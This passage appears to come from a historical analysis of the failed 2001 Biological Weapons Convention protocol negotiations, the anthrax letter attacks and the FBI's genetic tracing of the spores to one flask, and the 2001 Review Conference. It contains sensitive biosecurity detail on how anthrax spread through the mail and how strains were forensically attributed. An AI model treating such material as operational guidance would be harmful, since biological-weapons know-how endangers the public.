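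These numbers are as arbitrary as the first set, but they show where the disagreement lies. The supporters' case depended on other governments noticing something suspicious, being willing to accuse a fellow member in public, and winning the vote in the Executive Council. The treaty's history was not encouraging, since members had hardly used its existing complaint procedures. Rosenberg herself expected investigations to be rare because of the political repercussions. The supporters' case also depended on cheating governments caring about a modest risk of exposure, and a government that had already decided to break the treaty might not.

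Mahley's argument assumed that a cheating state would lose little by working outside its declared sites, and that investigations would add little to what intelligence services could do alone. He was much less firm about the second point than about random visits. He told reporters that investigations of suspect sites were not among the main American objections and could have some value if they were aimed at places under particular suspicion. He said they could not be effective within this protocol, but did not explain why. His arithmetic was a sound argument against relying on random visits, but it did not address investigations, the part of the protocol he thought might work, so it was incomplete as an argument against the whole protocol.

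Both sides could find support in the experience of inspections in Iraq. According to Rosenberg, UNSCOM's inspectors were good at spotting details that did not fit a site's stated purpose and at seeing which questions to ask, although they had more difficulty getting hard proof. But they had far wider rights than the protocol's visitors would have had.

### The chemical treaty as a false model

Mahley thought that the negotiators had gone wrong at the start by copying the Chemical Weapons Convention. The ingredients of chemical weapons also have commercial uses, but for economic reasons companies make them in a limited number of plants. Because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive, these plants need equipment that an expert can recognise. The members of the chemical treaty could therefore require a declaration for every such plant and inspect each one regularly. An undeclared plant was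 in itself grounds for suspicion.

He argued that none of this holds in biology, where almost any sizeable facility could be turned to weapons work under some conditions. Visiting even the declared sites as regularly as chemical inspectors visit theirs would require an organisation and specialists with rare skills that no delegation was willing to pay for.

Comparing the two treaties, Rosenberg notes that the chemical treaty already covers many of the same places, because it applies to toxins and because companies make most drugs by chemical processes. Its challenge inspections can in principle reach any site, including biological ones. This is good evidence that American companies could tolerate inspections, but it does not rebut Mahley's correct claim that inspectors can recognise a chemical weapons plant much more easily than a biological one. Negotiators had adjusted the model by replacing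 regular visits with random ones and stricter access rules with host control, but each change also made the visits less informative.

He called for "new and innovative paradigms" and promised that the United States would propose some before the Review Conference in November. Asked for examples, he mentioned codes of ethics for scientists, better resistance to disease, more members for the treaty and a stronger Australia Group. Some of these were useful, and he conceded that they could exist alongside a protocol. According to *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001), a senior U.S. official told reporters in Washington the same day that the real problem was states that had signed the treaty and were lying about it. The proposals had little to do with that problem, since a code of ethics, for example, does not show whether a government is lying.

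### Biodefence and trade secrets

The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks and so, Mahley said, the most to lose. He saw no good level of disclosure, because a cheat could legally hide work in any facilities the rules exempted, while rules that covered everything would make the risk to American secrets "truly unbearable". He added that other countries also had a stake in this, because the United States shared its research results with them.

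The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Sees "Significant Risks" in Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) contains a shorter version of the same case, which a spokesman gave in Washington. Graham Pearson replied to it in the Harvard Sussex quarterly that September. He wrote that the draft required no national security information in declarations of biodefence work. It also protected every state's right to develop defences, in the same words as the chemical treaty, and the United States had never complained that those words endangered its chemical defences. Other governments with biodefence programmes did not share the American fears.

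The wording that Pearson quotes addresses only part of the objection, because a right to do defensive research is not quite a right to keep it secret. A laboratory's location and general nature can be sensitive when its work is close to the line between defence and offence. The quarterly's editorial argued that this was a reason to declare such work. A routine declaration would generally reassure other states, while a newspaper leak of the same facts would make them suspicious. On 4 September, the New York Times disclosed secret American projects of this kind, citing officials who said the need to protect them was a significant reason for the rejection.

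Mahley worried that visitors could learn business secrets without taking a formula or a microbe, simply by seeing the plant. A plant's total capacity shows how large a market its owner expects, and the layout of its equipment may show why it produces more cheaply than its rivals. To hide this, a company would have to cover up many innocent-looking things, and visitors might still work out the rest. Covering so much would also make the company look guilty. A rival or a hostile government could then make an accusation that the company could disprove only by revealing what it had been protecting.

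He also said that visitors would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a plant that was violating the treaty. This is compatible with the claim that visits could reveal too much about an honest company. Visitors can see a plant's capacity and layout, but compliance depends on the purpose of the work, which they cannot see. Mahley told reporters that no amount of information from visits could support a judgement about compliance.

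The replies were stronger on the size of the risk:

- Pearson pointed out that the whole United States would have received seven or fewer random visits a year, a tiny fraction of the inspections that its regulators already carried out.
- Other countries, most of them American allies, had reported 12 trial visits during the negotiations. By Rosenberg's account, all of them concluded that companies could protect confidential information and that visits would increase confidence in compliance. The United States had reported none.
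- Mahley had told Congress in September 2000 that experience under the chemical treaty showed how to protect such information, and that he was confident of reaching an equal level of protection for biology.

Governments that wanted visits ran many of the trials, so the results are not decisive. But the United States offered less evidence for its side. The draft protocol also partly addressed the worry that refusing access would look like guilt, because it would have barred visitors from mentioning a refusal in their report.

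Some American objections were wrong about the protocol's text. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, said on 28 July that the protocol would let Libyan and Iraqi inspectors into American drug companies. As Pearson noted, inspectors would have worked for the international organisation, not their own governments, and a host could have excluded inspectors of any nationality.

Rosenberg suspected that officials used industry to hide their own concerns. Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter, and said that the companies' published opinions did not oppose every international agreement. Their accounts of industry's role were similar, since Rosenberg reports that the industry's associations had avoided taking any position on the composite text.

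### The Senate and export controls

The US Constitution requires the Senate to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. Mahley said that his delegation had explained for years what a protocol must contain to have a chance of Senate approval, and that the composite text did not meet some of these conditions. He did not list the conditions in the speech. He admitted that some of them could in theory help a cheat, but argued that any abuse would be obvious. He told reporters that some governments had ignored the conditions because they wrongly expected the United States to give way at the end.

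This was a serious practical point, because a protocol that the United States never joined would have been worth much less. Without the list, however, outsiders could not tell whether a few changes would have satisfied the Senate. The United States had belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and Rosenberg considers that treaty more intrusive than the draft protocol. This precedent suggests that inspections alone did not rule out ratification, but it is weak evidence of what the Senate would have accepted in 2001. A government can also campaign for a treaty it wants. Rosenberg credits the first President Bush's determination with the completion of the chemical treaty, and nobody at that level had taken up the protocol in the same way.

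Mahley was angriest about export controls. That week he had heard one delegation say that all parallel control systems would have to dissolve once the protocol took effect. He told the group that the BWC was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty" and that the United States would never give up the Australia Group to get a protocol. He was also puzzled that some governments wanted something in return for accepting security measures, since he thought they were the most likely to face a biological threat.

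Mahley was arguing against demands on export controls that Tóth had already turned down. Rosenberg writes that the composite text left each state full discretion over its exports. Pearson thought the text would even have strengthened controls, because it would have required every member to regulate its transfers. Mahley also attacked attempts to define the treaty's terms and to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks, which Tóth had resisted too. These complaints explain why American officials disliked the negotiations and might fear another round of concessions, but they are weak reasons for rejecting the composite text.

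### Old objections and a new conclusion

Bush's officials presented the decision as a continuation of Clinton's policy. The unnamed senior official counted 37 objections, one fewer than Rosenberg, and said that all the agencies agreed on them and that Clinton's officials had shared the same concerns. He concluded that the protocol had "zero benefits". Powell claimed on 29 July that the Clinton administration would probably have made the same decision. In *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Whitehair and Brugger contrast this with the response of Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council and wrote that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

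Mahley had led the delegation under both presidents and said he had made the same points throughout. Pearson and colleagues tested this claim against the working papers that delegations submitted. The United States had produced about 16 of more than 450, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. Its papers dealt mostly with cooperation, investigations, clarification visits and biodefence declarations, and did not read like those of a government that rejected the whole approach. The low count proves little by itself, since Rosenberg and Ward both describe American agencies as too divided to agree on proposals. But it fits the view that Washington had many objections to parts of the protocol for years and decided only in 2001 that together they outweighed any possible benefit.

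The two administrations thus seem to have agreed on much of the list but drawn different conclusions from it. Clinton's officials had the same doubts about verification but negotiated anyway.

### Was agreement within reach?

Ward argues that the American decision made little difference. By July, he writes, the negotiations were in disarray, and Western governments would have had to choose between a protocol that damaged the treaty and no protocol at all. He sees no basis for holding the United States ultimately responsible.

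The opening days of the session look very different in Pearson's record for the Harvard Sussex quarterly. Brazil spoke for 36 states, including Mexico, South Africa and Turkey, from several blocs, and called the composite text the basis for a quick conclusion. Belgium spoke for 28 European Union members and associated countries. Cuba, which had signed the statement of 4 May demanding a return to the rolling text, was now ready to negotiate on Tóth's version. India, which had kept silent about the text in the spring, said that the text needed only "limited adjustments" and was close to a final solution. An official near the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol.

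These governments risked little by saying so. Rissanen (2001) reports in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* that some delegates suspected certain states of rushing to endorse the text to "score cheap points" before the Americans rejected it. The quoted speeches give this some support. Russia, China and Pakistan called for a protocol by the end of the year, but none of them accepted the composite text in the remarks Pearson records. Iran was ready to discuss it and expected "give and take". Ward counts all four, along with India, among the main obstacles.

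Tóth told the session that the six subjects of the informal talks in May still needed work. Australia was disappointed by the American decision but said that the fate of the talks depended on much more than that (Rissanen, 2001, *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*). It pointed to real differences among the other delegations and to countries that had never shown any urgency.

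More than 50 endorsements therefore show wide agreement on which document to negotiate from, but much less on what it should say. They still count against Ward's argument, because seven states had asked the group in May to put the text aside, and by late July Iran and Cuba were prepared to work on it. Ward also acknowledges that the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban negotiations had ended in a similar way, with a chairman's text becoming most of the final agreement after some further concessions. He thought the discontent in 2001 was deeper, but he had left his post five months before the session.

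The group could have finished the protocol by 17 August, but it would have been difficult, and the available record does not show whether it would have succeeded. Even if Ward is right about August, his conclusion about responsibility does not follow. Delegations that miss a deadline can meet again the next year, and the 1994 mandate had no expiry date. By refusing any amended version of the text, the United States also ruled out a later agreement along the same lines.

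### Going ahead without the United States

On the afternoon of 25 July, just after the delegates had heard the American refusal, a senior UN official, Jayantha Dhanapala, read them a message from Secretary-General Kofi Annan urging them to redouble their efforts. Japan said it was disappointed and that American participation was imperative. Canada and South Africa expressed regret. Cuba complained that the world was hostage to America's "hegemonic" interests.

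The next day the European Union rejected the American view that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, and Russia spoke of a full rejection of six years' work. Brazil said that no disarmament treaty could be foolproof. Iran said that everyone else could have saved thousands of days of work if the Americans had declared their opposition to the whole idea years earlier. China did not comment until the last day.

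Most reactions were milder than might be expected. Delegates had had time to prepare for the news, and Rissanen thinks some governments also wanted to keep attention on the United States and away from their own reluctance. The European Union said it looked forward to the promised American proposals, but several diplomats privately doubted there would be any.

The other countries could have tried to finish the protocol without the United States. Pearson urged them to do so through a resolution of the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. He thought the protocol would take at least as long to come into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also needed 65 ratifications and had taken four years. The protocol's supporters could use that time to win over the United States. Nicholas Sims, writing in the same issue, suggested that the United States might stand aside and let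 the group record a consensus, with the American position in a footnote.

By the end of the second week, delegations had decided not to continue without the United States. Many said in private that a protocol would be meaningless without the country with the largest biotechnology industry. Some also expected China and Russia to stay out if the United States did, leaving only the protocol's supporters to inspect one another. Pearson and colleagues later faced a similar problem when they answered, in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (2002), the American charge that the protocol would create a false sense of security. They argued that violators would be unlikely to join, for fear of exposure. In that case the protocol would not have falsely reassured honest members about the violators, but inspectors would also have had no access to the countries that most needed inspection.

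Governments also put up little resistance for practical reasons. Few had planned for so complete a rejection. Most of their policy officials were in Geneva with the delegations, and because it was August, many capitals had too few officials at work to send new instructions.

### A session without a report

With no protocol to negotiate, the group turned to its report. Delegates first argued about who should receive it. Brazil, South Africa, New Zealand and several others wanted to send it to a special conference just before the Review Conference in November. Germany, Japan and Australia objected that a special conference was meant to receive a finished protocol, and Germany feared that holding one might put the group's future in doubt. The United States reportedly sent formal messages to its Western partners asking them to take a common position on the matter.

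Despite this poor start, the delegations agreed on 16 August to say that the group had not been able to fulfil its mandate and that the mandate remained in force. They also agreed to invite the Review Conference to consider how the group could finish its task, to mention a possible special conference afterwards, and to attach both the rolling text and the composite text.

The delegations could not agree on how to describe in the report what had happened on 25 July. Tóth proposed writing only that delegations had expressed their views and that there was no consensus for continuing substantial negotiations. Iran said that something was missing. Iran and Cuba wanted the report to name the United States. The United States had already warned that it would block any report that did so, and it would not accept the phrases "one delegation" or "a delegation" either. Chile, Mexico and Brazil nevertheless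 suggested "one delegation" as a compromise, and Cuba and Iran seemed willing to accept it.

When that failed, the Non-Aligned Movement offered to accept Tóth's wording if the report included the session's speeches as an annex. The Western states refused because they disliked the precedent, although the VEREX experts had once annexed a statement to one of their own reports. As a last resort, Tóth proposed a one-paragraph report containing only the agreed words about the mandate. The Western states were ready to accept it, but several non-aligned states said it was not enough.

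In the early hours of 18 August, Tóth closed the session and declared that there was no report. A report would not have bound anyone, but it would have recorded that every delegation, including the American one, considered the mandate valid and the work unfinished. Rissanen thought the United States might have gained most from the quarrel, because it avoided being named and the other delegations had exposed their own divisions.

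## The anthrax letters and the search for the sender (September 2001–2014)

On 18 September 2001, a month after Tóth closed the session in Geneva, a postal centre near Trenton, New Jersey, postmarked two envelopes containing anthrax spores. One was addressed to Tom Brokaw, a news presenter at NBC, and the other to the editor of the New York Post. Two more, addressed to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy in Washington, were postmarked on 9 October. Each envelope held a photocopied note, dated "09-11-01", that wished death to America and Israel. The fullest official account is the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), which takes its title from the FBI's name for the case.

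Anthrax also broke out at American Media, a tabloid publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, although nobody ever found an envelope there. The Justice Department therefore counts at least five envelopes. *Anthrax* (2014), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts at least seven. It adds letters to ABC and CBS, where people fell ill and investigators found spores but no envelope.

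### Illness along the route of the mail

Doctors confirmed the first case, in a photo editor at American Media in Florida, on 4 October. By then nine people had symptoms, and doctors had attributed some of the skin infections to causes such as spider bites. The sender posted the letters to the senators between 6 and 9 October, after officials announced the Florida case.

Public health investigators eventually found 22 cases, which *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) describes one by one. Eleven people had inhalational anthrax, caused by breathing in spores, and five of them died. The other 11 had the skin form and survived. Nine of the 11 cases that followed the September letters were skin infections, while seven of the eight that followed the October letters were inhalational. This comparison of the two mailings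 leaves out three of the 22 cases.

Twelve of the 22 patients handled mail for a living, and six were media employees at the targeted offices. The dead were the photo editor, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in rural Connecticut. Griffith, Mead and colleagues (2003), in *Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax in an Elderly Woman, Connecticut, 2001*, found no spores in the Connecticut woman's home but found them on 4 of the 13 sorting machines at the regional postal centre. The Justice Department believes that she caught the disease from mail contaminated by other mail.

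Officials responded fastest where someone had seen powder. A member of Senator Daschle's staff opened the letter addressed to him on 15 October, and the people nearby promptly received antibiotics. Of 625 people who gave nasal swabs, 28 had been exposed, but none of the 22 people who developed anthrax from the letters worked in Daschle's office. The Brentwood sorting centre in Washington, which had handled the letter before it was opened, did not close until 21 October, the day the first of two Brentwood workers died.

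About 10,000 people considered at risk took preventive antibiotics. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms, by the Justice Department's count, and tests found them in seven of 26 buildings on Capitol Hill. Brentwood reopened in December 2003 and the Trenton centre in March 2005. The total clean-up cost was about $320 million, according to an estimate in *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide*, a study of decontamination methods.

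### What investigators knew during the Review Conference

The FBI recovered the first of the notes on 12 October. The notes pointed to al-Qaeda, but investigators did not take them at face value. They considered a foreign state, an international terrorist group, a domestic group and a lone sender, and looked especially at governments that had or once had offensive biological programmes, a group that included Iraq. They found that al-Qaeda had been trying to start such a programme in 2001, but never found a link between al-Qaeda and the letters.

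In late 2001, Peter Jahrling, a scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute, said publicly that someone had "weaponised" the spores, meaning treated them so that they would spread more easily. His claim made state involvement seem more likely than it should have. Later tests found no such treatment, and Jahrling withdrew the statement in 2008, calling it an honest mistake.

The first sign that the anthrax came from an American laboratory also appeared in October 2001, when scientists working with the FBI identified the bacteria as the Ames strain. Scientists have isolated this strain from nature only once, from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. They sent it to the Army institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, known as USAMRIID, which over the years shared it with other laboratories. The clue was strong but inconclusive. Many anthrax specialists wrongly believed that the strain was common,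 and investigators later counted 15 American and three foreign laboratories that had held it before the attacks.

The Review Conference opened on 19 November and broke up on 7 December. Very little of the evidence now associated with the case existed on either date:

| | 19 November 2001 | 7 December 2001 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 21 cases diagnosed, four deaths | 22 cases, five deaths | A laboratory worker testing samples for the investigation caught skin anthrax (reported March 2002) |
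| Letters | Four recovered, all with Trenton postmarks | No change | Investigators traced them to a mailbox in Princeton (August 2002) |
| Spores | Ames strain | Ames strain, with a few odd-looking colonies | FBI linked them to one flask (2007) |
| Sender | Unknown, with a foreign state still possible | Unknown, with a foreign state still possible | Justice Department closed the case against Bruce Ivins (2010) |

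The table shows what investigators knew, and the diplomats in Geneva probably knew less. A delegate could reasonably have suspected an American laboratory because of the strain, but could not have known that the FBI would accuse a government scientist.

### The suspicion of Steven Hatfill

Within four months of the attacks, eight people had named Steven Hatfill, who had worked at USAMRIID from 1997 to 1999, to the FBI. Agents searched his flat in June 2002, and by August the public knew he was under investigation.

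The circumstances looked bad for him. He had had access to the Ames strain, he had given presentations about an imaginary anthrax attack by post, and two days before each mailing he had collected an antibiotic used against anthrax. The antibiotic turned out to be partly for a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, and biodefence specialists often used such attack scenarios in training. The FBI finally excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask it came to regard as the source.

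### How genetic comparison led to one flask

Identifying the strain had narrowed the possible sources to laboratories that held it, but stocks of the same strain are almost identical. The FBI found a way to tell them apart after a technician grew bacteria from the letters and a small percentage of the colonies differed from the rest in colour, texture or growth. Scientists traced some of these differences to mutations, small changes in the DNA, and contractors developed tests for four of them, called A1, A3, D and E. A stock containing all four mutations would be a possible ancestor of the spores in the letters.

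In 2002 the FBI began collecting samples from every laboratory it knew to hold the strain. Of the 1,059 usable samples, eight tested positive for all four mutations. In 2007 the FBI concluded from the laboratories' records that all eight came from a single flask at USAMRIID, RMR-1029, which Bruce Ivins had created in 1997 for research on anthrax vaccines.

The spores in the flask were at most ancestors of the attack material. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) points out that someone would have had to grow new spores from them. The council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, did the review at the FBI's request.

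### The case against Bruce Ivins

Ivins was one of the country's leading anthrax researchers and had himself helped the FBI with the investigation by supplying samples. The Justice Department relied on a good deal of evidence besides the flask:

- He had worked alone late at night in the laboratory that held the flask just before each mailing. He had not done so regularly before and did not do so afterwards, and he could not give investigators a convincing reason.
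- He feared that his vaccine programme would be closed down. The attacks revived it.
- The envelopes came from a batch sold in Maryland and Virginia, and the closest matches had gone to the post office where he rented a box.
- He often posted letters and packages from distant towns under false names. The mailbox in Princeton stood outside a building used by a student society that had obsessed him for decades.
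- The FBI considered one set of samples he had given it questionable, because it lacked the mutations found in other samples from the flask.

Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to ask for permission to seek an indictment. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

No court tested this evidence, and none of the physical traces on the letters led to him. The envelopes carried no fingerprints, and the fibres on them matched nothing that agents had seized. The only human DNA came from an FBI technician who had contaminated the sample. Investigators also compared the notes with copies from machines near every known laboratory that held the virulent strain, but found no match.

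Ivins's night work is stronger evidence than anything about his character, because it fits both mailings and is hard to explain otherwise. But the suspicion of Hatfill is a reason for caution. His behaviour had also seemed to form a pattern once agents began looking at him, and they cleared him because of the flask. The case against Ivins therefore depends heavily on how strong the link is between the flask and the letters.

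### What the scientific reviews concluded

The National Research Council accepted that the spores belonged to the Ames strain and that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask. But it found the link "not as conclusive as stated" by the Justice Department and concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It also found no scientific basis for the department's claim that the sender must have had significant technical skill.

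One of its concerns was that the same mutations might have arisen separately in different stocks. GAO tested this by dividing the FBI's samples according to their laboratories' dealings with the laboratory that held the flask. This is how often each mutation appeared:

| Mutation | Laboratories with direct transfers (739 samples) | Laboratories with indirect transfers (201 samples) | Laboratories with no transfers (119 samples) |
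|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0% |
| A3 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| D | 6.6% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| E | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Mutation D was as common in unrelated laboratories as in those with direct transfers, so finding it is weak evidence of where a sample came from. The other three mutations never appeared in the unrelated samples, so they are much better evidence for the FBI.

A rough calculation shows how strong that evidence is. If a mutation occurs in a share *p* of unrelated stocks, the chance of missing it in 119 independent samples is (1 − *p*)^119, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 2.5 per cent. Each of the three mutations could therefore plausibly occur in up to one unrelated stock in 40. If they also arose independently of one another, all three would appear together by chance in at most about one stock in 64,000.

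Neither assumption is safe. Many of the samples were copies or relatives of one another, so 119 samples contain less information than 119 separate stocks would. A1 and A3 are associated with the same type of odd-looking colony, and a laboratory's growing conditions might favour several mutations at once. In 2007 a team of scientists advised the FBI to study how those conditions affect the mutations, but the FBI did not do the studies that could have answered the question. Nobody has measured the true chance of a coincidence, which could be far higher than one in 64,000.

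The tests could also miss mutations that were present. GAO found 14 pairs of samples in the collection that came from the same stock, and only three pairs gave identical results on every test. In one pair, the first sample was positive on all the tests and the second was negative on all of them. The scientist who had supplied both told GAO that he had not followed the FBI's instructions when selecting the second. These inconsistent results weaken the argument from Ivins's questionable samples, and they mean that a negative result did not clear a laboratory. The council also thought that the genetic evidence about a disputed sample from Ivins was weaker than the Justice Department claimed.

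GAO then estimated which other samples might have come from stocks with all four mutations. It found 16 with more than a 1 per cent chance, but 15 of them came from the two laboratories that had supplied the original eight. The sixteenth came from a laboratory with no link to the flask. GAO put its chance at between zero and 19 per cent, and three other copies of the same material tested negative for all four mutations. This supports the FBI's case, because allowing for missed mutations added only one laboratory to the two already identified.

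It does not help with stocks missing from the collection. About 29 per cent of the samples came from FBI searches rather than from the laboratories' own submissions, and one laboratory had submitted three samples before a search produced 68 more. The council could not conclude that the FBI had found every laboratory with the strain. Late in its work, the council also learned of samples from an undisclosed overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Some of these gave inconsistent signs of Ames DNA, but no live anthrax bacteria grew from any of them. The council asked for a review of the classified material.

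Neither body took a position on whether Ivins was guilty. Their findings make the flask the best-supported source but do not rule out others.

*The genome sequence of Bacillus anthracis strain "Bundesheer"* (Mayerhofer-Rochel, Plicka and colleagues, June 2026) presents a draft genome of anthrax bacteria isolated in 2001 from a postal sack at the American embassy in Vienna. The bacteria may have come from mail that the letters had contaminated. They closely resemble the original Ames strain, but this resemblance does not by itself connect them to the flask.

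### Could the protocol have prevented the attack?

Even if the delegates had agreed on the protocol in August 2001, ratification would probably have taken years. The question is therefore what the protocol might have done if it had already been in operation and the United States had been a member.

If the Justice Department is right, the attack began in a lawful laboratory. Under the protocol, the United States would very probably have had to declare USAMRIID as a large biodefence facility, and inspectors might have visited it. They would have found the anthrax bacteria they expected from the declaration, and a vaccine programme that explained why the institute kept them. Applying the treaty's test of purpose, they would have concluded that the institute was behaving properly, without learning what one employee intended to do.

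Visitors under the draft protocol would have had difficulty noticing missing material. FBI investigators checked the flask's log against laboratory notebooks and questioned the researchers who had received material. They found 14 withdrawals before the attacks that Ivins had not logged. The visitors could not have made the same checks, because they had no right to see any particular document. The yearly declaration would not have revealed the missing material either, since the draft asked biodefence facilities to report their holdings only in broad ranges.

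The protocol would also have required members to make violations a crime under their own laws, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. That would have been useful in countries without such laws, but the United States already had them, and prosecutors were preparing to charge Ivins with using a weapon of mass destruction.

Laboratory oversight is a better argument. Before a government can declare its laboratories, it has to find out where they are and what they work with. The United States already had a register of laboratories that worked with anthrax, but the FBI could not be sure it was complete. Agents had to compile their own list of laboratories with the Ames strain, using transfer records, interviews, scientific papers and the inventories of more than 100 laboratories. Having to file accurate declarations every year might have led officials to keep better records, which could have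 saved the investigators some time.

To stop an insider, a laboratory needs rules on who may enter, whether anyone may work alone, and how staff account for what they remove. The draft protocol left these rules to governments, and the United States tightened its own after the attacks without a protocol in place.

### Could it have helped to find the sender?

The protocol's procedure for investigating alleged use of biological weapons would have suited the attack better than its visits would have. Other members could hardly have blocked an investigation that the United States requested on its own territory.

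But even the largest team the draft protocol allowed, 30 people working eight hours a day for 30 days, would have put in only 7,200 hours. The FBI and the postal inspectors spent more than 600,000 hours on the case, about 83 times as many. They also issued more than 5,750 subpoenas, interviewed over 10,000 witnesses, and waited years for genetic tests that did not exist in 2001. An international team could have confirmed that an attack had taken place, which nobody doubted, but it would have had no comparable powers and would have left long before the tests were ready.

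The protocol might have been more useful abroad. In the autumn of 2001 the FBI could not rule out a foreign state as the sender, and it needed other governments' cooperation to examine sites overseas. If evidence had pointed to a laboratory in a country that refused to cooperate, the United States could have used the protocol to demand an investigation there. Other governments would also have found an international team's findings easier to believe than an American accusation, and an innocent government could have used those findings to defend itself. But the suspected country would have had to be a member of the protocol, and it could still have restricted what the team saw.

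These conclusions do not depend much on whether Ivins was guilty. If another scientist took the spores from any of the known laboratories, the protocol would still have had to deal with an insider at a lawful workplace. The protocol would have mattered more if the spores came from a hidden foreign programme that had obtained the Ames strain. The FBI found no evidence of such a programme, but the National Research Council thought the overseas samples should be examined further.

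## The Review Conference is suspended and resumes without a protocol (November 2001–November 2002)

In July, Mahley had promised that the United States would offer alternatives to the protocol before the Review Conference met. President Bush announced seven on 1 November 2001. Pearson and colleagues reprint his list. By then, four people had died from the anthrax letters, and the FBI did not know who had mailed them. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, added some detail in Geneva on 19 November in his *US Statement to the Fifth BWC Review Conference* (2001).

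| Bush's proposal | Kind of measure | Detail from Bolton |
|---|---|---|
| Strict criminal laws against banned work, with strong extradition rules | National | Any person who did banned work would commit a crime |
| Oversight of the security and genetic engineering of dangerous microbes | National | Strict rules on access and transfers; oversight of high-risk experiments |
| Responsible conduct in studying, using, modifying and shipping microbes | National | Safety rules based on World Health Organization (WHO) or similar guidelines |
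| A code of ethics for bioscientists | Voluntary, for scientists | A professional code for those who work with dangerous microbes |
| Better disease control and expert response teams | Voluntary cooperation | Emergency help on request; more support for the WHO |
| Procedures for dealing with doubts about compliance | Voluntary cooperation | Exchanges of information and visits, by mutual consent |
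| A UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and alleged use | Commitment between states | Members would have to accept inspectors if the UN secretary-general decided to send them |

Only the UN procedure would have obliged a government to let anyone in. It covered outbreaks and alleged attacks but not a suspect laboratory where nobody had fallen ill. The American delegation wanted an agreement that *Left in Limbo* (Rissanen, 2002) describes as politically binding, meaning it would not have had the force of a treaty. Bush himself said the proposals were not a complete solution.

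Pearson and colleagues found little new in the list. The 1996 Review Conference had already urged members to pass criminal laws and noted the importance of keeping intruders out of laboratories. The composite text would have made the criminal laws compulsory. Bolton preferred national measures because governments could adopt them without years of negotiation. But members had a poor record of acting on such appeals, as the yearly information exchange had shown.

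Pearson and colleagues were less fair about the UN procedure. The secretary-general could already investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but only in a country that invited him. Bolton's wording of the American proposal would have required members to accept the inspectors, yet Pearson and colleagues complained that the proposal did not address the need for an invitation. They were right, however, that the American delegation never worked out the details.

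### Bolton names six countries

Ninety-one member states took part in the conference, with Tóth as president. Bolton spoke early on the first day and said that he would "name names". His claims about the six countries varied a good deal in strength:

- Iraq had a programme whose existence was "beyond dispute", and the United States strongly suspected that it had improved the programme since UN inspections stopped in 1998.
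- North Korea had produced biological agents, might have turned them into weapons, and could probably make enough for military use within weeks of deciding to.
- Iran had probably produced agents and turned them into weapons.
- Libya and Syria had offensive programmes at the research stage and might be able to make small quantities.
- Sudan had a "growing interest" in starting a programme.

Syria had signed the treaty without ratifying it, and Sudan had not joined, so only the other four could have violated it as members. Bolton said the United States would contact more countries privately. He also said his government did not yet know where the anthrax letters came from.

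He called the protocol a false assurance. He argued that states with secret programmes would not have declared them, and that joining would have given them a "stamp of approval" while honest members relaxed. Afterwards he told reporters that it was no use "piling one convention on top of another" if governments were ready to break the first. He said nobody would be safe behind a "Maginot treaty", a reference to the French fortifications that the German army went round in 1940.

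Bolton's main example was Iraq, where UNSCOM's inspectors had unprecedented powers and still could not fully dismantle the biological programme. But he also said that Iraq had admitted to having an offensive programme only under pressure from UNSCOM and because one of Iraq's weapons directors was about to defect. By his own account, then, inspectors had helped to expose a programme they could not eliminate. The protocol's inspectors would have had much weaker powers, so the example does not show that they would have helped to expose such a programme.

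Bolton also said that the United States would not enter into agreements that allowed "rogue states" to develop biological weapons. Pearson and colleagues applied this test to his own proposals and found that none passed. Criminal laws, for instance, are little use against a government that runs the weapons programme itself. No agreement on biological weapons could pass the test, and Bolton applied it only to the protocol. He did tell reporters that his proposals were not perfect.

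A journalist asked whether the United States would pursue its accusations through the treaty's consultation procedure, as Cuba had done in 1997. Bolton replied that he saw no need, because American information was good enough to justify the accusations. Other governments could not check that information, and Iran, Iraq and Libya denied the charges. Iraq said that UNSCOM had ensured that its programme was destroyed, and that it feared an American attack under the pretext of stopping proliferation.

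Rissanen reports that the naming of countries surprised many delegates, though it had happened before. Pearson and colleagues recall that the United States and Britain accused Iraq and the Soviet Union at the 1991 Review Conference, which then recorded in its declaration that some members had grave doubts about compliance. Yeltsin admitted the next year that the accusation against the Soviet Union was true.

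### The opposite lesson

More than thirty delegations spoke in the two-day opening debate. Most condemned the attacks of 11 September and expressed alarm about the anthrax letters. Many, including the European Union and Iran, concluded that joint agreements were needed to strengthen the treaty. Belgium, speaking for the EU and its associated countries, said that multilateral disarmament was "more than ever essential" to keep such weapons from terrorists. Norway made the same argument for a legally binding agreement.

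They disagreed about what to do next:

- Russia wanted the Ad Hoc Group to meet again in the first half of 2002.
- The Rio Group of 19 Latin American and Caribbean states wanted the conference to reaffirm the group's mandate so that it could finish the protocol.
- The European Union called it essential that the mandate stay in force, but did not ask for a new session and was willing to work on other measures.
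- Britain asked members to put their disappointment aside. It still wanted binding measures, and proposed a scientific panel that would meet at least once a year.
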